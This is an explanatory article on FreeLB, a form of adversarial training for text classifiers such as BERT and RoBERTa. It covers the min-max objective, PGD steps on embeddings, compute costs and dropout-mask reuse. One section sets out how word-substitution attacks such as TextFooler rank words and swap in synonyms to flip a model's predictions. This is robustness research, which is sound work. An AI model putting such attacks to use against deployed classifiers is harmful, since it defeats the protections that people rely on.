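# Free adversarial training by accumulated gradients, and its effect on the robustness of language models

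## Adversarial training on text: the background

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to each input that raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the changed inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this practical for image classifiers by using the model's gradients to compute the changes with little computation. On text, the method often also improves accuracy on unmodified inputs.

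The main drawback of adversarial training is that a good search for perturbations takes several rounds of computation for every update of the model. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) introduced "free large-batch" training, which averages the parameter gradients that each round already produces into a single update. Most experiments with FreeLB and similar methods have used text classifiers.

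### From a text to a class

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. Many of the classifiers in this literature start from BERT, a network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google described in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and produces a vector for each piece of it, based on the words on both sides. Google first trained it to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning turns it into a classifier by adding a small output layer and training all the weights further on labelled examples of a single task. This approach is old but still in use. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found fine-tuned encoders competitive with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets, and often better, at a tenth to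 a hundredth of the cost.

BERT's tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special marker in front. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, 768 numbers long in BERT-base, the smaller version of the model. Training changes the table along with the model's other parameters. BERT adds two more vectors to the embedding, one for the token's position and one that distinguishes the first sentence from the second when the input is a pair. FreeLB perturbs only the token embedding.

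The vectors then pass through twelve layers, in which each token's vector takes in information from the others. The classifier uses only the final vector of the marker at the front. It multiplies this vector by the output layer's weights to get one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

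The loss measures how wrong the model's output is. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. A backward computation then yields the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. A parameter update moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. One forward and one backward computation on a batch of texts make up a pass, the usual unit of compute.

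Such a classifier can be accurate on ordinary texts and still change its answer when a few words are replaced with synonyms. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) took a sentence from a film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", and changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". A reader would call both versions negative, but the classifier, a recurrent network, gave them opposite labels. BERT failed in the same way on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, changing its answer when "The child is at the beach" became "The youngster is at the shore". These altered inputs are adversarial examples, which the model gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from inputs it gets right.

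### Why embeddings can move and words cannot

An attacker can use the gradient to construct adversarial images because pixels are numbers, and each can be made slightly brighter or darker in whichever direction raises the loss. Words can't be adjusted slightly in this way. A word enters the network as a position in the vocabulary or, equivalently, as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at that position and zeros everywhere else. Adding a hundredth of a gradient to this vector produces one that is no longer one-hot and so doesn't denote any word. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) made this point. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) still starts from the same obstacle, that δ can't be added to x because x is a string of symbols and δ is a list of numbers.

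The gradient can still help choose words. HotFlip, a 2017 attack that *destroR* (2025) summarizes, uses the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors to estimate which letter or word swap would raise the loss most. But this only ranks the possible swaps by a linear estimate, which may not hold over the distance that a swap moves the input.

The embeddings are the first place in the network where a small perturbation makes sense. If Z is a matrix whose rows are the one-hot vectors of a text's *n* tokens, and V is the embedding table, then the product X = ZV consists of the *n* matching rows of V. The entries of X are real numbers, so one can add a perturbation δ of the same shape, run the rest of the network on X + δ, and get the gradient of the loss with respect to δ from the usual backward computation. However, X + δ generally doesn't correspond to any sentence. Zhu and colleagues openly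 accept this because they want the effects of adversarial training and don't need actual adversarial texts.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal of adversarial training as a minimization wrapped around a maximization. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use for text, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

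θ stands for all the model's parameters, including the embedding table V, and f_θ is the model that turns embeddings into class probabilities. Z is a text, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution from which such pairs come. 𝔼 is the average over those pairs, which training approximates one batch at a time. L is the loss, X = ZV is the text's embeddings, and δ is the perturbation. The double bars with the subscript F denote the Frobenius norm, which extends the ordinary length of a vector to a matrix and equals the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm bound ε is the largest norm δ may have. Since the norm covers the whole text, a perturbation can be concentrated on one word or spread over all of them.

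For fixed weights, the inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss that any perturbation within the bound can cause. The outer minimization finds the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. If the inner maximum is small for some text, no perturbation of length ε or less can make the loss on that text large.

Adversarial training assumes that the label y stays the same for every allowed δ. A person can check that the label still fits a slightly altered photograph, but nobody can read a perturbed embedding, so for text the assumption depends on keeping ε small.

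### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which in this role climbs the loss. It starts from a small random perturbation or from zero and repeats the following step, with t counting the repetitions:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right),\qquad g(\delta_t)=\nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

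1. Run one pass on X + δ_t and take the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Divide g by its own length. Only the direction remains, so a text with a tiny gradient gets as large a step as any other.
3. Multiply by the step size α and add the result to the current perturbation.
4. Project, which is what Π stands for. If the new perturbation is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε and keep its direction. Otherwise leave it as it is.

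Suppose the perturbation δ has two components instead of thousands, with ε = 0.6, α = 0.5 and a starting value of (0, 0). If the first gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the normalized gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the new perturbation is (0.3, 0.4). The projection leaves this unchanged because its length, 0.5, is less than ε. If the next gradient is (0, 2), the step leads to (0.3, 0.9). Its length is about 0.95, which exceeds ε, so the projection scales it back to roughly (0.19, 0.57).

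Each repetition is one ascent step. PGD training takes several of these steps, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final perturbed input and updates the weights once.

The loss has many separate peaks, so PGD might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on images by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test examples. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, though the researchers note that an isolated higher peak could still exist. An update computed at the worst perturbation might also fail to lower the worst-case loss, because a different perturbation may be the worst one afterwards. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition held for the networks in that study, so the researchers relied on the observation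 that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Work on text adopted both the procedure and its justification from the work on images.

### Clean accuracy in images and in text

Adversarial training usually lowers an image model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues found an early exception when they reduced the error on clean handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, however, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training, which gave it 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack that had access to its weights. Robust image models still show this loss. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models. Where a figure for exactly the same architecture existed, the average gap in clean accuracy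 ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that on some tasks no training method can produce a classifier with both high clean accuracy and high robustness. In their example, one input feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are weakly correlated with it. A classifier that combines the weak features can be more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can reverse all their correlations with tiny changes to the input. Any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack. In experiments on images, they also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training examples.

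Text behaved differently from the start. Miyato and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2017, worked with a recurrent network and a single ascent step of full length ε. They trained on the sum of the clean loss and the loss on the perturbed embeddings. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, since the model could otherwise have made any fixed perturbation harmless by letting its embeddings grow. Test error fell on all five datasets:

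| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Error without perturbation | Error with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 24,792 | 6.24% | 5.61% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 15,564 | 7.40% | 7.12% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review snippets) | 9,596 | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 560,000 | 0.90% | 0.79% |

Scarce data may explain part of the gain but can hardly explain all of it, because DBpedia has over half a million labelled texts and still shows a small gain. Noise alone does not explain the gain either. When Miyato and colleagues replaced the gradient-based perturbation on IMDB with a random one, error fell only to 7.20%. A random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so to a first approximation it does not change the loss.

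In the embeddings learned with ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words occur in the same grammatical positions. After adversarial training it was the nineteenth, so a small step from "good" led less easily to "bad".

Miyato and colleagues proposed adversarial training on word embeddings purely to reduce overfitting, not as a defence. They reasoned that a perturbed embedding matches no word and that an attacker has no access to the embedding layer. Finding out whether the method also protects against changes to actual words requires a different kind of test.

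### Word-substitution attacks and accuracy under attack

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) sorts attacks on text by whether they alter characters, words or sentences. A spell-checker can easily catch altered characters, but word-substitution attacks leave no misspellings. These attacks search for synonyms or near-synonyms that change the classifier's prediction.

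The best-known of them is TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues. The attacker cannot see inside the model but can submit texts and see the predictions with their confidence scores. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the prediction shifts. It skips function words such as "the". Then it takes the top-ranked word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms, which are the words closest to it in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms. It keeps those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence's meaning close enough to the original, as scored by a separate encoder. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, the attack picks the one closest in meaning and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word.

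This reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed on average. On AG's News, a dataset of short news items in four topics, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%. The ranking matters a great deal, since accuracy on the news items was still 80.8% when the words were chosen at random.

The second figure in each pair is accuracy under attack, the share of test texts the classifier still gets right after an attack has tried to alter them. Texts it already got wrong also count as wrong here, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same texts. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports both measures for a range of defences, and later work has generally done the same.

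Accuracy under attack depends on which changes the attacker may make, and low accuracy partly reflects altered texts that no careful writer would produce. Jin and colleagues found that human raters mostly gave the original and altered film reviews the same label (92% agreement), but they also list bad synonym substitutions, such as "testify the ransom money" where the original had "shows". In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two synonym attacks and found that 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. Tightening the similarity limits to match human judgement lowered the attacks' success rate by more than 70 percentage points. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants recognized 60.3% of word-based adversarial texts as the work of a computer.

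Li and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the limits in advance. Their attackers could change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in an IMDB review, try at most 50 synonyms per word, and make only a limited number of queries to the model. Under these rules, an undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy against TextFooler on AG's News, compared with the 12.5% that Jin and colleagues had measured without a cap on changed words. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Samples are also often small, because each attack can take hundreds of queries. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) used 500 IMDB reviews for its TextFooler test. With 500 texts and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a difference of two or three points between two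 defences may well be due to chance.

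## How several ascent steps become one parameter update

PGD training uses only the last of its passes on each batch to update the weights. The earlier passes could also supply gradients for the weights, because computing the gradient for δ requires backpropagating through the same layers. FreeLB keeps these gradients and averages them.

### One backward computation, two gradients

Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its input vector *h* by a weight matrix *W* and hands the result, *a* = *Wh*, on to the layers above. The backward computation starts at the loss and works down. By the time it reaches this layer, it has produced a vector *s*, which holds the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of *a*. Two products follow from *s*:

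$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=s\,h^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=W^{\top}s$$

The product on the left is the gradient for the layer's weights, and it needs only the *h* stored during the forward pass. The product on the right is the signal for the layer below, which repeats the same two calculations. At the bottom of the network, the signal reaches the perturbed embeddings X + δ. Because X + δ is a sum, the gradient with respect to X + δ is also the gradient with respect to δ.

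Ordinary fine-tuning already carries the signal this far, because it trains the embedding table. Reading off the gradient for δ therefore adds almost nothing to a normal pass. Zhu and colleagues make the converse point that the parameter gradients add almost no overhead once one computes the gradient of the input. This is slightly overstated, because it holds only in comparison with a pass that computes the parameter gradients anyway and discards them. A program that needed only the gradient for δ could skip the left-hand product in every layer. In the large matrix multiplications that make up most of BERT's arithmetic, the forward product and the two backward products take about equal work, so skipping one would save roughly a third of the pass.

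### Algorithm 1, line by line

Zhu and colleagues set out the method as Algorithm 1 of their paper. Its settings are the norm bound ε, the step size α, the number of rounds K and the learning rate τ. For each batch B of labelled texts, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ₀ for each text. Every entry is a random number between −ε and ε, divided by the square root of the number of entries.
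2. Set the gradient store *g* to zero.
3. Run a pass on X + δ₀. Average the parameter gradient over the texts in the batch and add 1/K of it to the store.
4. Take the gradient for δ from the same pass and use it for one ascent step, with the normalization and projection of PGD. The result is δ₁.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from the new perturbation until there have been K rounds.
6. Multiply the store by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

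In symbols, round *t* and the final update are

$$g_t=g_{t-1}+\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)\in B}\Big[\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,g_K$$

The division in step 1 keeps the starting point inside the norm bound. If every entry took its most extreme value, δ₀ would have length exactly ε. The average square of a uniform random number between −1 and 1 is one third, so the typical length is ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. In BERT-base, a text of 25 tokens gives δ more than 19,000 entries, so the length hardly varies between draws.

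The parameters don't change until step 6, so all K stored gradients come from the same model. The gradient of an average loss equals the average of the gradients, so *g*_K is exactly the gradient of a batch K times as large, with K differently perturbed copies of every text. This is why the name includes "large-batch". In the notes to their code in *Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues also describe the method as approximately a larger batch filled out with adversarial examples at different distances from the clean input. The copies pass through the model one after another, so the hardware needs to hold the intermediate values of only one copy at a time.

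The accumulated update adds very little code to an ordinary training loop. *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes a version of about twenty lines in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The paper's method, FLAG, applies the update to graph neural networks, which classify things such as products or molecules from their features and links. Chen Zhu and Tom Goldstein worked on both FreeLB and FLAG.

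The listing relies on PyTorch's default of adding the gradient from each backward pass to the one already stored for a parameter, so gradients accumulate across rounds unless the program clears them. The program clears the weight gradients once per batch and the perturbation gradient once per round. It also divides the loss by the number of rounds, K, before each backward pass, which scales the parameter gradients by 1/K. The perturbation gradient shrinks by the same factor, but this has no effect because FLAG uses only the sign of each entry. In FreeLB, dividing the gradient by its own length cancels the factor.

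### The last perturbation goes unused

In round K, Algorithm 1 computes the parameter gradient at δ_{K−1} and then takes one more ascent step, to δ_K. No pass follows, so δ_K never affects the weights. The model trains on δ₀ through δ_{K−1}, so there are K passes but only K − 1 ascent steps that affect the result. With K = 1, the method would amount to training with random noise.

The pseudocode for FLAG contains the same redundant step, but the program listing by Kong and colleagues omits it. For M rounds, their program runs M backward passes and updates the perturbation M − 1 times. *Unifying gradient regularization for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which builds on FLAG, counts the rounds in the same way.

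The difference between K and K − 1 is proportionally large when K is small. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 for four of the eight tasks in their main table of settings. With K = 2, the update averages two gradients, the first at a random point and the second one ascent step away. A random perturbation barely changes the loss, so the first gradient is close to that of ordinary training with a little noise, while the second is that of single-step adversarial training. This mixture resembles the method of Miyato and colleagues, although their single step started from the clean embedding and had the full length ε. PGD training with two ascent steps would take its whole parameter gradient at δ₂, a point that FreeLB with K = 2 never trains on.

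### The update worked by hand

A model with a single weight *w* is enough to show the arithmetic. Its score is *w*(*x* + δ) and the correct label is +1, so the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^{−*w*(*x*+δ)}). Both *w* and *x* start at 1, with ε = 0.5, α = 0.3, K = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. δ starts at 0 instead of a random value to keep the numbers simple.

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, which is 1/(1 + e^{*w*(*x*+δ)}). The two gradients are then

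$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-p\,(x+\delta),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}=-p\,w$$

Both gradients contain *p*, which the backward pass computes from the loss, and each then takes one more multiplication. The gradient for δ is negative in every round, and dividing it by its length leaves −1, so each ascent step lowers δ by 0.3. The update subtracts the weight's gradient, so each round adds *p*(*x* + δ) to the weight's increase, before division by K and multiplication by the learning rate.

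| Round | δ | *x* + δ | Loss | *p* | Upward push on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3133 | 0.2689 | 0.2689 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4032 | 0.3318 | 0.2323 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4741 | 0.3775 | 0.1888 |

The ascent step in round 2 leads to −0.6, which the projection moves back to −0.5. The three pushes average 0.2300, and multiplying by the learning rate gives a change of 0.0230, so the new weight is 1.0230. PGD training would use only the point δ = −0.5 and give a weight of 1.0189, while ordinary training would use only the clean input and give 1.0269. The last ascent step, in round 3, leads to −0.8, which the projection also moves back to −0.5, so in this example PGD training gives the same weight with two ascent steps as with three.

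The push gets weaker as the loss rises because it is the product of *p* and the input. From round 1 to round 3, *p* grows by about 40%, but the input falls by half. In a real network, the K gradients also point in different directions, and averaging them weakens the components that differ between them.

### What δ changes in a text

The perturbation δ has one row for each token. The rows are independent, so a word that occurs twice in a text can move in two different directions. After the update, the program discards δ.

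Zhu and colleagues do not perturb the position and segment vectors, but for BERT this restricts the search less than it seems to. BERT adds these vectors to the token embedding before any other processing, so shifting the token embedding affects the layers above exactly as an equal shift in the position vector would. The choice would matter more in a network that feeds in position information separately.

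The norm bound ε covers the whole text, so a perturbation spread evenly over *n* tokens moves each of them by ε/√*n*. That is a fifth of ε in a text of 25 tokens and a twentieth in a text of 400. The same ε therefore allows much smaller changes per word in a long film review than in a single sentence, unless the gradient concentrates on a few words. For questions with several candidate answers, Zhu and colleagues join the embeddings of all the question-and-answer pairs and add one perturbation to the whole, so in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, one bound covers five inputs.

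Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they don't rescale the embeddings, so the embeddings could again grow during training until the perturbation has little effect. The risk is probably small in fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained embeddings and changes them only a little.

### The published settings

Zhu and colleagues tuned ε, α and K separately for each task in GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tests. They worked with RoBERTa-large, a larger encoder of BERT's design with longer pre-training, and listed the best combinations that they found:

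| Task | What the model judges | ε | α | K | Estimated length of δ_{K−1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 0.15 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.13 |
| QQP | whether two questions ask the same thing | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| SST-2 | whether a film-review sentence is positive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.36 |
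| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.11 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.4 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.24 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.2 | 0.025 | 3 | 0.13 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.008 |

ε lies between 0.15 and 0.6 and α between 0.025 and 0.15, except on WNLI, where the perturbations are far smaller. The four main tasks with K = 2 have the most training data, from 67,000 examples for SST-2 to 393,000 for MNLI, so the saving in passes is largest there. The other settings on these eight tasks, including the learning rate and the number of iterations, match ordinary RoBERTa fine-tuning, except for a different learning rate on MRPC.

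The values of ε follow no obvious rule. MNLI and RTE are nearly the same task and have similar bounds, but the bound for SST-2 is four times that of RTE. Kong and colleagues point out that images have a recognized limit below which people can't see a change, but word embeddings have no such limit, so ε has to be chosen by trial and error. The values also depend on the model. If another encoder's embeddings were twice as long, the same ε would be half as large relative to them.

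The last column is an estimate that follows from Algorithm 1 as printed. The random start has a length of about ε/√3. Since it is almost perpendicular to the gradient, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length after K − 1 ascent steps. If all the steps point the same way, which makes the result as long as possible, it is

$$\|\delta_{K-1}\|_F\approx\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+(K-1)^2\alpha^2}$$

This estimate is less than ε on every task, ranging from 60% of ε on SST-2 to 88% on QNLI and STS-B. If the training followed the printed algorithm, the projection would therefore rarely have changed a perturbation that the model trained on, and ε would mainly have set the size of the random start. Zhu and colleagues note that the random start could still allow a perturbation to reach ε when K steps of length α fall short of it, but by this estimate that would be uncommon.

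On SST-2, the random part is also much longer (about 0.35) than the single ascent step that counts (0.1). The shorter step can still do most of the harm because it follows the gradient.

FLAG has no projection step. Kong and colleagues dropped it partly to have one fewer setting to tune, and partly because earlier work had found that large perturbations help a model generalize. The step size α and the number of rounds M still limit the perturbation's size. Each entry starts at a random value within α of zero, and each later move changes it by α, so after M − 1 moves its magnitude is at most Mα.

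Later methods for text also used few rounds. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025) reports that FreeLB and two related methods, TAVAT and InfoBERT, use three rounds by default, and attributes their small perturbations to this low number.

### Keeping the same dropout mask

RoBERTa's fine-tuning uses dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero in each training pass to discourage the network from relying too heavily on any one value. This selection is called the dropout mask. Software normally draws a new mask for every pass, and at test time the network keeps all its values.

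Using a new mask on each pass interferes with the search for a perturbation, because each mask in effect defines a slightly different network. The gradient from one pass shows how to raise the loss under that pass's mask, but the resulting perturbation may raise the loss less under the next pass's mask. When that happens, the parameter gradient from the next pass comes from a weaker adversarial example than intended.

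The remedy is to draw one dropout mask at the start of each batch and use it for all K passes. The model still trains under many masks over many batches, as in ordinary dropout. Zhu and colleagues compare this to variational dropout, which applies the same mask at every word in a recurrent network's input. A small drawback is that the gradient varies more than it would with a fresh mask for each pass, because averaging over K masks reduces the random variation that dropout adds.

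The effect was tested on three of the smaller GLUE tasks, with RoBERTa-large and K = 3. The scores are medians of five runs that differed only in random seed, with the standard deviation in brackets. For RTE and MRPC, the score is accuracy in per cent. For CoLA, it is the Matthews correlation multiplied by 100, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB, new mask in each pass | FreeLB, same mask throughout |
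|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.61 (1.67) | 87.14 (1.29) | 88.13 (1.21) |
| CoLA | 67.57 (1.30) | 69.31 (1.16) | 71.12 (0.90) |
| MRPC | 90.69 (0.54) | 90.93 (0.66) | 91.42 (0.72) |

Reusing the mask helped on all three tasks, and Zhu and colleagues did so in all their RoBERTa experiments. Only the CoLA gain, 1.81 points, is clearly larger than expected from chance with five runs each. MRPC's development set has 408 sentence pairs, so the gain of 0.49 points amounts to two more correct answers, and the gain of about one point on RTE amounts to roughly three. Without mask reuse, FreeLB still improved on ordinary fine-tuning, with about 60% of its full gain on RTE, half on CoLA and a third on MRPC.

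Mask reuse is the one part of the method that a standard training loop doesn't provide. In *How to implement reusable dropout for freeLB in pytorch?*, a PyTorch forum thread, a programmer found the authors' implementation quite complicated and then reported a shortcut: resetting the library's random seed. If the program sets the same seed before each of the K passes, the dropout layers draw the same random numbers and so produce the same masks. The seed has to change from batch to batch, or the whole training run would use a single set of masks.

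The FLAG listing has no line for reusing dropout masks, but Kong and colleagues found that FLAG and dropout worked together on a large network of products. A graph model reached 75.67% accuracy without dropout, 79.45% with dropout and 81.76% with dropout and FLAG. They did not test mask reuse on that dataset, so reusing masks might have raised the last figure further.

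## What "free" means: the cost in passes and in seconds

The "free" in FreeLB's name is relative to PGD training. Zhu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that adversarial training still has a significant overhead compared with ordinary training. This overhead affects only training, since a finished FreeLB model has the same layers as any other fine-tuned model and classifies text just as fast.

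### Counting the passes

Ordinary fine-tuning takes one pass per batch. PGD training with K ascent steps takes K + 1: the passes at δ₀ to δ_{K−1} give the gradients that move the perturbation, and one more pass at δ_K gives the gradient for the weights. FreeLB takes K passes, because it never runs the model at δ_K. It therefore saves one pass out of K + 1:

| K | Passes for fine-tuning | Passes for FreeLB | Passes for PGD training | Saving, 1/(K + 1) |
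|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 17% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 9% |

Zhu and colleagues used two or three rounds on GLUE. With that many rounds, FreeLB takes a quarter to a third less computation than PGD training, but still takes two or three times as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

This comparison slightly favours FreeLB, because PGD training with K ascent steps trains on a perturbation one step further out. A PGD run that stops at δ_{K−1}, the last point FreeLB trains on, takes K − 1 ascent steps and K passes, the same number of passes as FreeLB. FreeLB saves no time over this run, but it gets K parameter gradients instead of one. The additional gradients come from earlier, usually weaker perturbations.

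Published counts differ by one pass. Zhu and colleagues count K passes for both K-step PGD and FreeLB, which is why they speak of "no extra cost". *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) gives FreeLB 1 + S forward and 1 + S backward passes for S ascent steps. That matches Algorithm 1 if S excludes the unused last step (S = K − 1), but is one too many if S = K. For images, *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) lists adversarial training with 10 attack steps at 11 times the normal training budget, which matches K + 1.

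Zhu and colleagues also write that generating the perturbations slows training by an order of magnitude. This is about right for PGD training with 10 steps, but with two or three steps it takes only three or four times as much compute as fine-tuning.

These counts treat every pass as taking the same amount of compute. If PGD code skipped the unneeded weight gradients in its first K passes, each of those would take about a third less compute, and the total would be equivalent to about 2K/3 + 1 full passes. At K = 2 that is 2.33 against FreeLB's 2, and at K = 3 the two methods would take the same compute. At K = 5, FreeLB would take about 15% more. The saving in the table therefore depends on PGD code that computes the weight gradients in every pass and discards those from the first K.

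### Measured training times

In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) timed one epoch of BERT-base training on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. They ran every adversarial method with five steps. The batch size was 32 for SST-2, 8 for QNLI and 4 for IMDB, so the times can be compared only within a column.

| | SST-2 | QNLI | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 260 s | 1,193 s | 1,059 s |
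| FreeLB | 1,041 s | 4,340 s | 4,457 s |
| PGD training | 1,305 s | 5,571 s | 5,664 s |
| FreeLB ÷ fine-tuning | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| PGD training ÷ fine-tuning | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Time FreeLB saves over PGD training | 20% | 22% | 21% |

An epoch of PGD training takes longer than an epoch of FreeLB by 264 seconds on SST-2, 1,231 on QNLI and 1,207 on IMDB. Each difference is close to the time for an epoch of fine-tuning, as expected if PGD training takes exactly one more pass per batch. The ten epochs that Liu and colleagues ran would take about 12.4 hours on IMDB with FreeLB and 2.9 hours with fine-tuning.

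For K = 5, the pass count predicts that FreeLB takes 5 times as long as fine-tuning and PGD training 6 times as long, but both methods took about one pass less than that. Perhaps the setting of five steps meant five passes for PGD training and four for FreeLB, which would also explain why FreeLB's saving over PGD training is nearer to 20% than to 17%. Alternatively, some work, such as loading the texts and applying the update, may happen once per batch however many passes there are. This work would have to take up between a fifth and a third of fine-tuning time to account for FreeLB's times, but PGD training should then have been 5 to 8% faster than it was. The published figures are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

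Liu and colleagues also timed two methods related to FreeLB. TAVAT, which starts from stored perturbations for individual tokens, took about as long as FreeLB. InfoBERT, which adds two terms to the loss, took 2,174 seconds on SST-2 and 19,279 on IMDB, or 18 times as long as fine-tuning. Flooding, which uses no perturbations, took at most 5% longer than fine-tuning.

A second set of timings fits the count less well. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) found that FreeLB with two steps took 1.8 times as long as fine-tuning on SST-2. With four steps it took 3.9 times as long on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Both results are close to the expected 2 and 4. On IMDB, however, four steps also took only 1.8 times as long. Work done once per batch could explain this only if it made up nearly three quarters of ordinary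 training time, which is implausible for reviews of over 200 words, so the IMDB figure is probably best ignored.

Timings per epoch don't include the search for good hyperparameters. FreeLB adds three (ε, α and K) to those of fine-tuning. Trying just three values of each in every combination takes 27 training runs, each several times as long as a fine-tuning run.

### The cost of attacking words during training

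Adversarial training can also use real altered texts. The program runs a word-substitution attack on the training texts and uses the results as training data, so the model trains on the kind of input an attacker would send. But the attack has to search for each altered text separately. If a text has N words with M possible substitutes each, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions, and the attack has to query the model to find which ones raise the loss.

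In tests by Liu and colleagues, TextFooler sent an undefended BERT an average of 112 queries for each SST-2 sentence and 1,533 for each IMDB review. A query needs only a forward computation, and Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward computation as twice the work of a forward one, so three queries take about as much computation as one full pass. Attacking one IMDB review therefore takes the equivalent of roughly 500 passes, compared with two to five for FreeLB.

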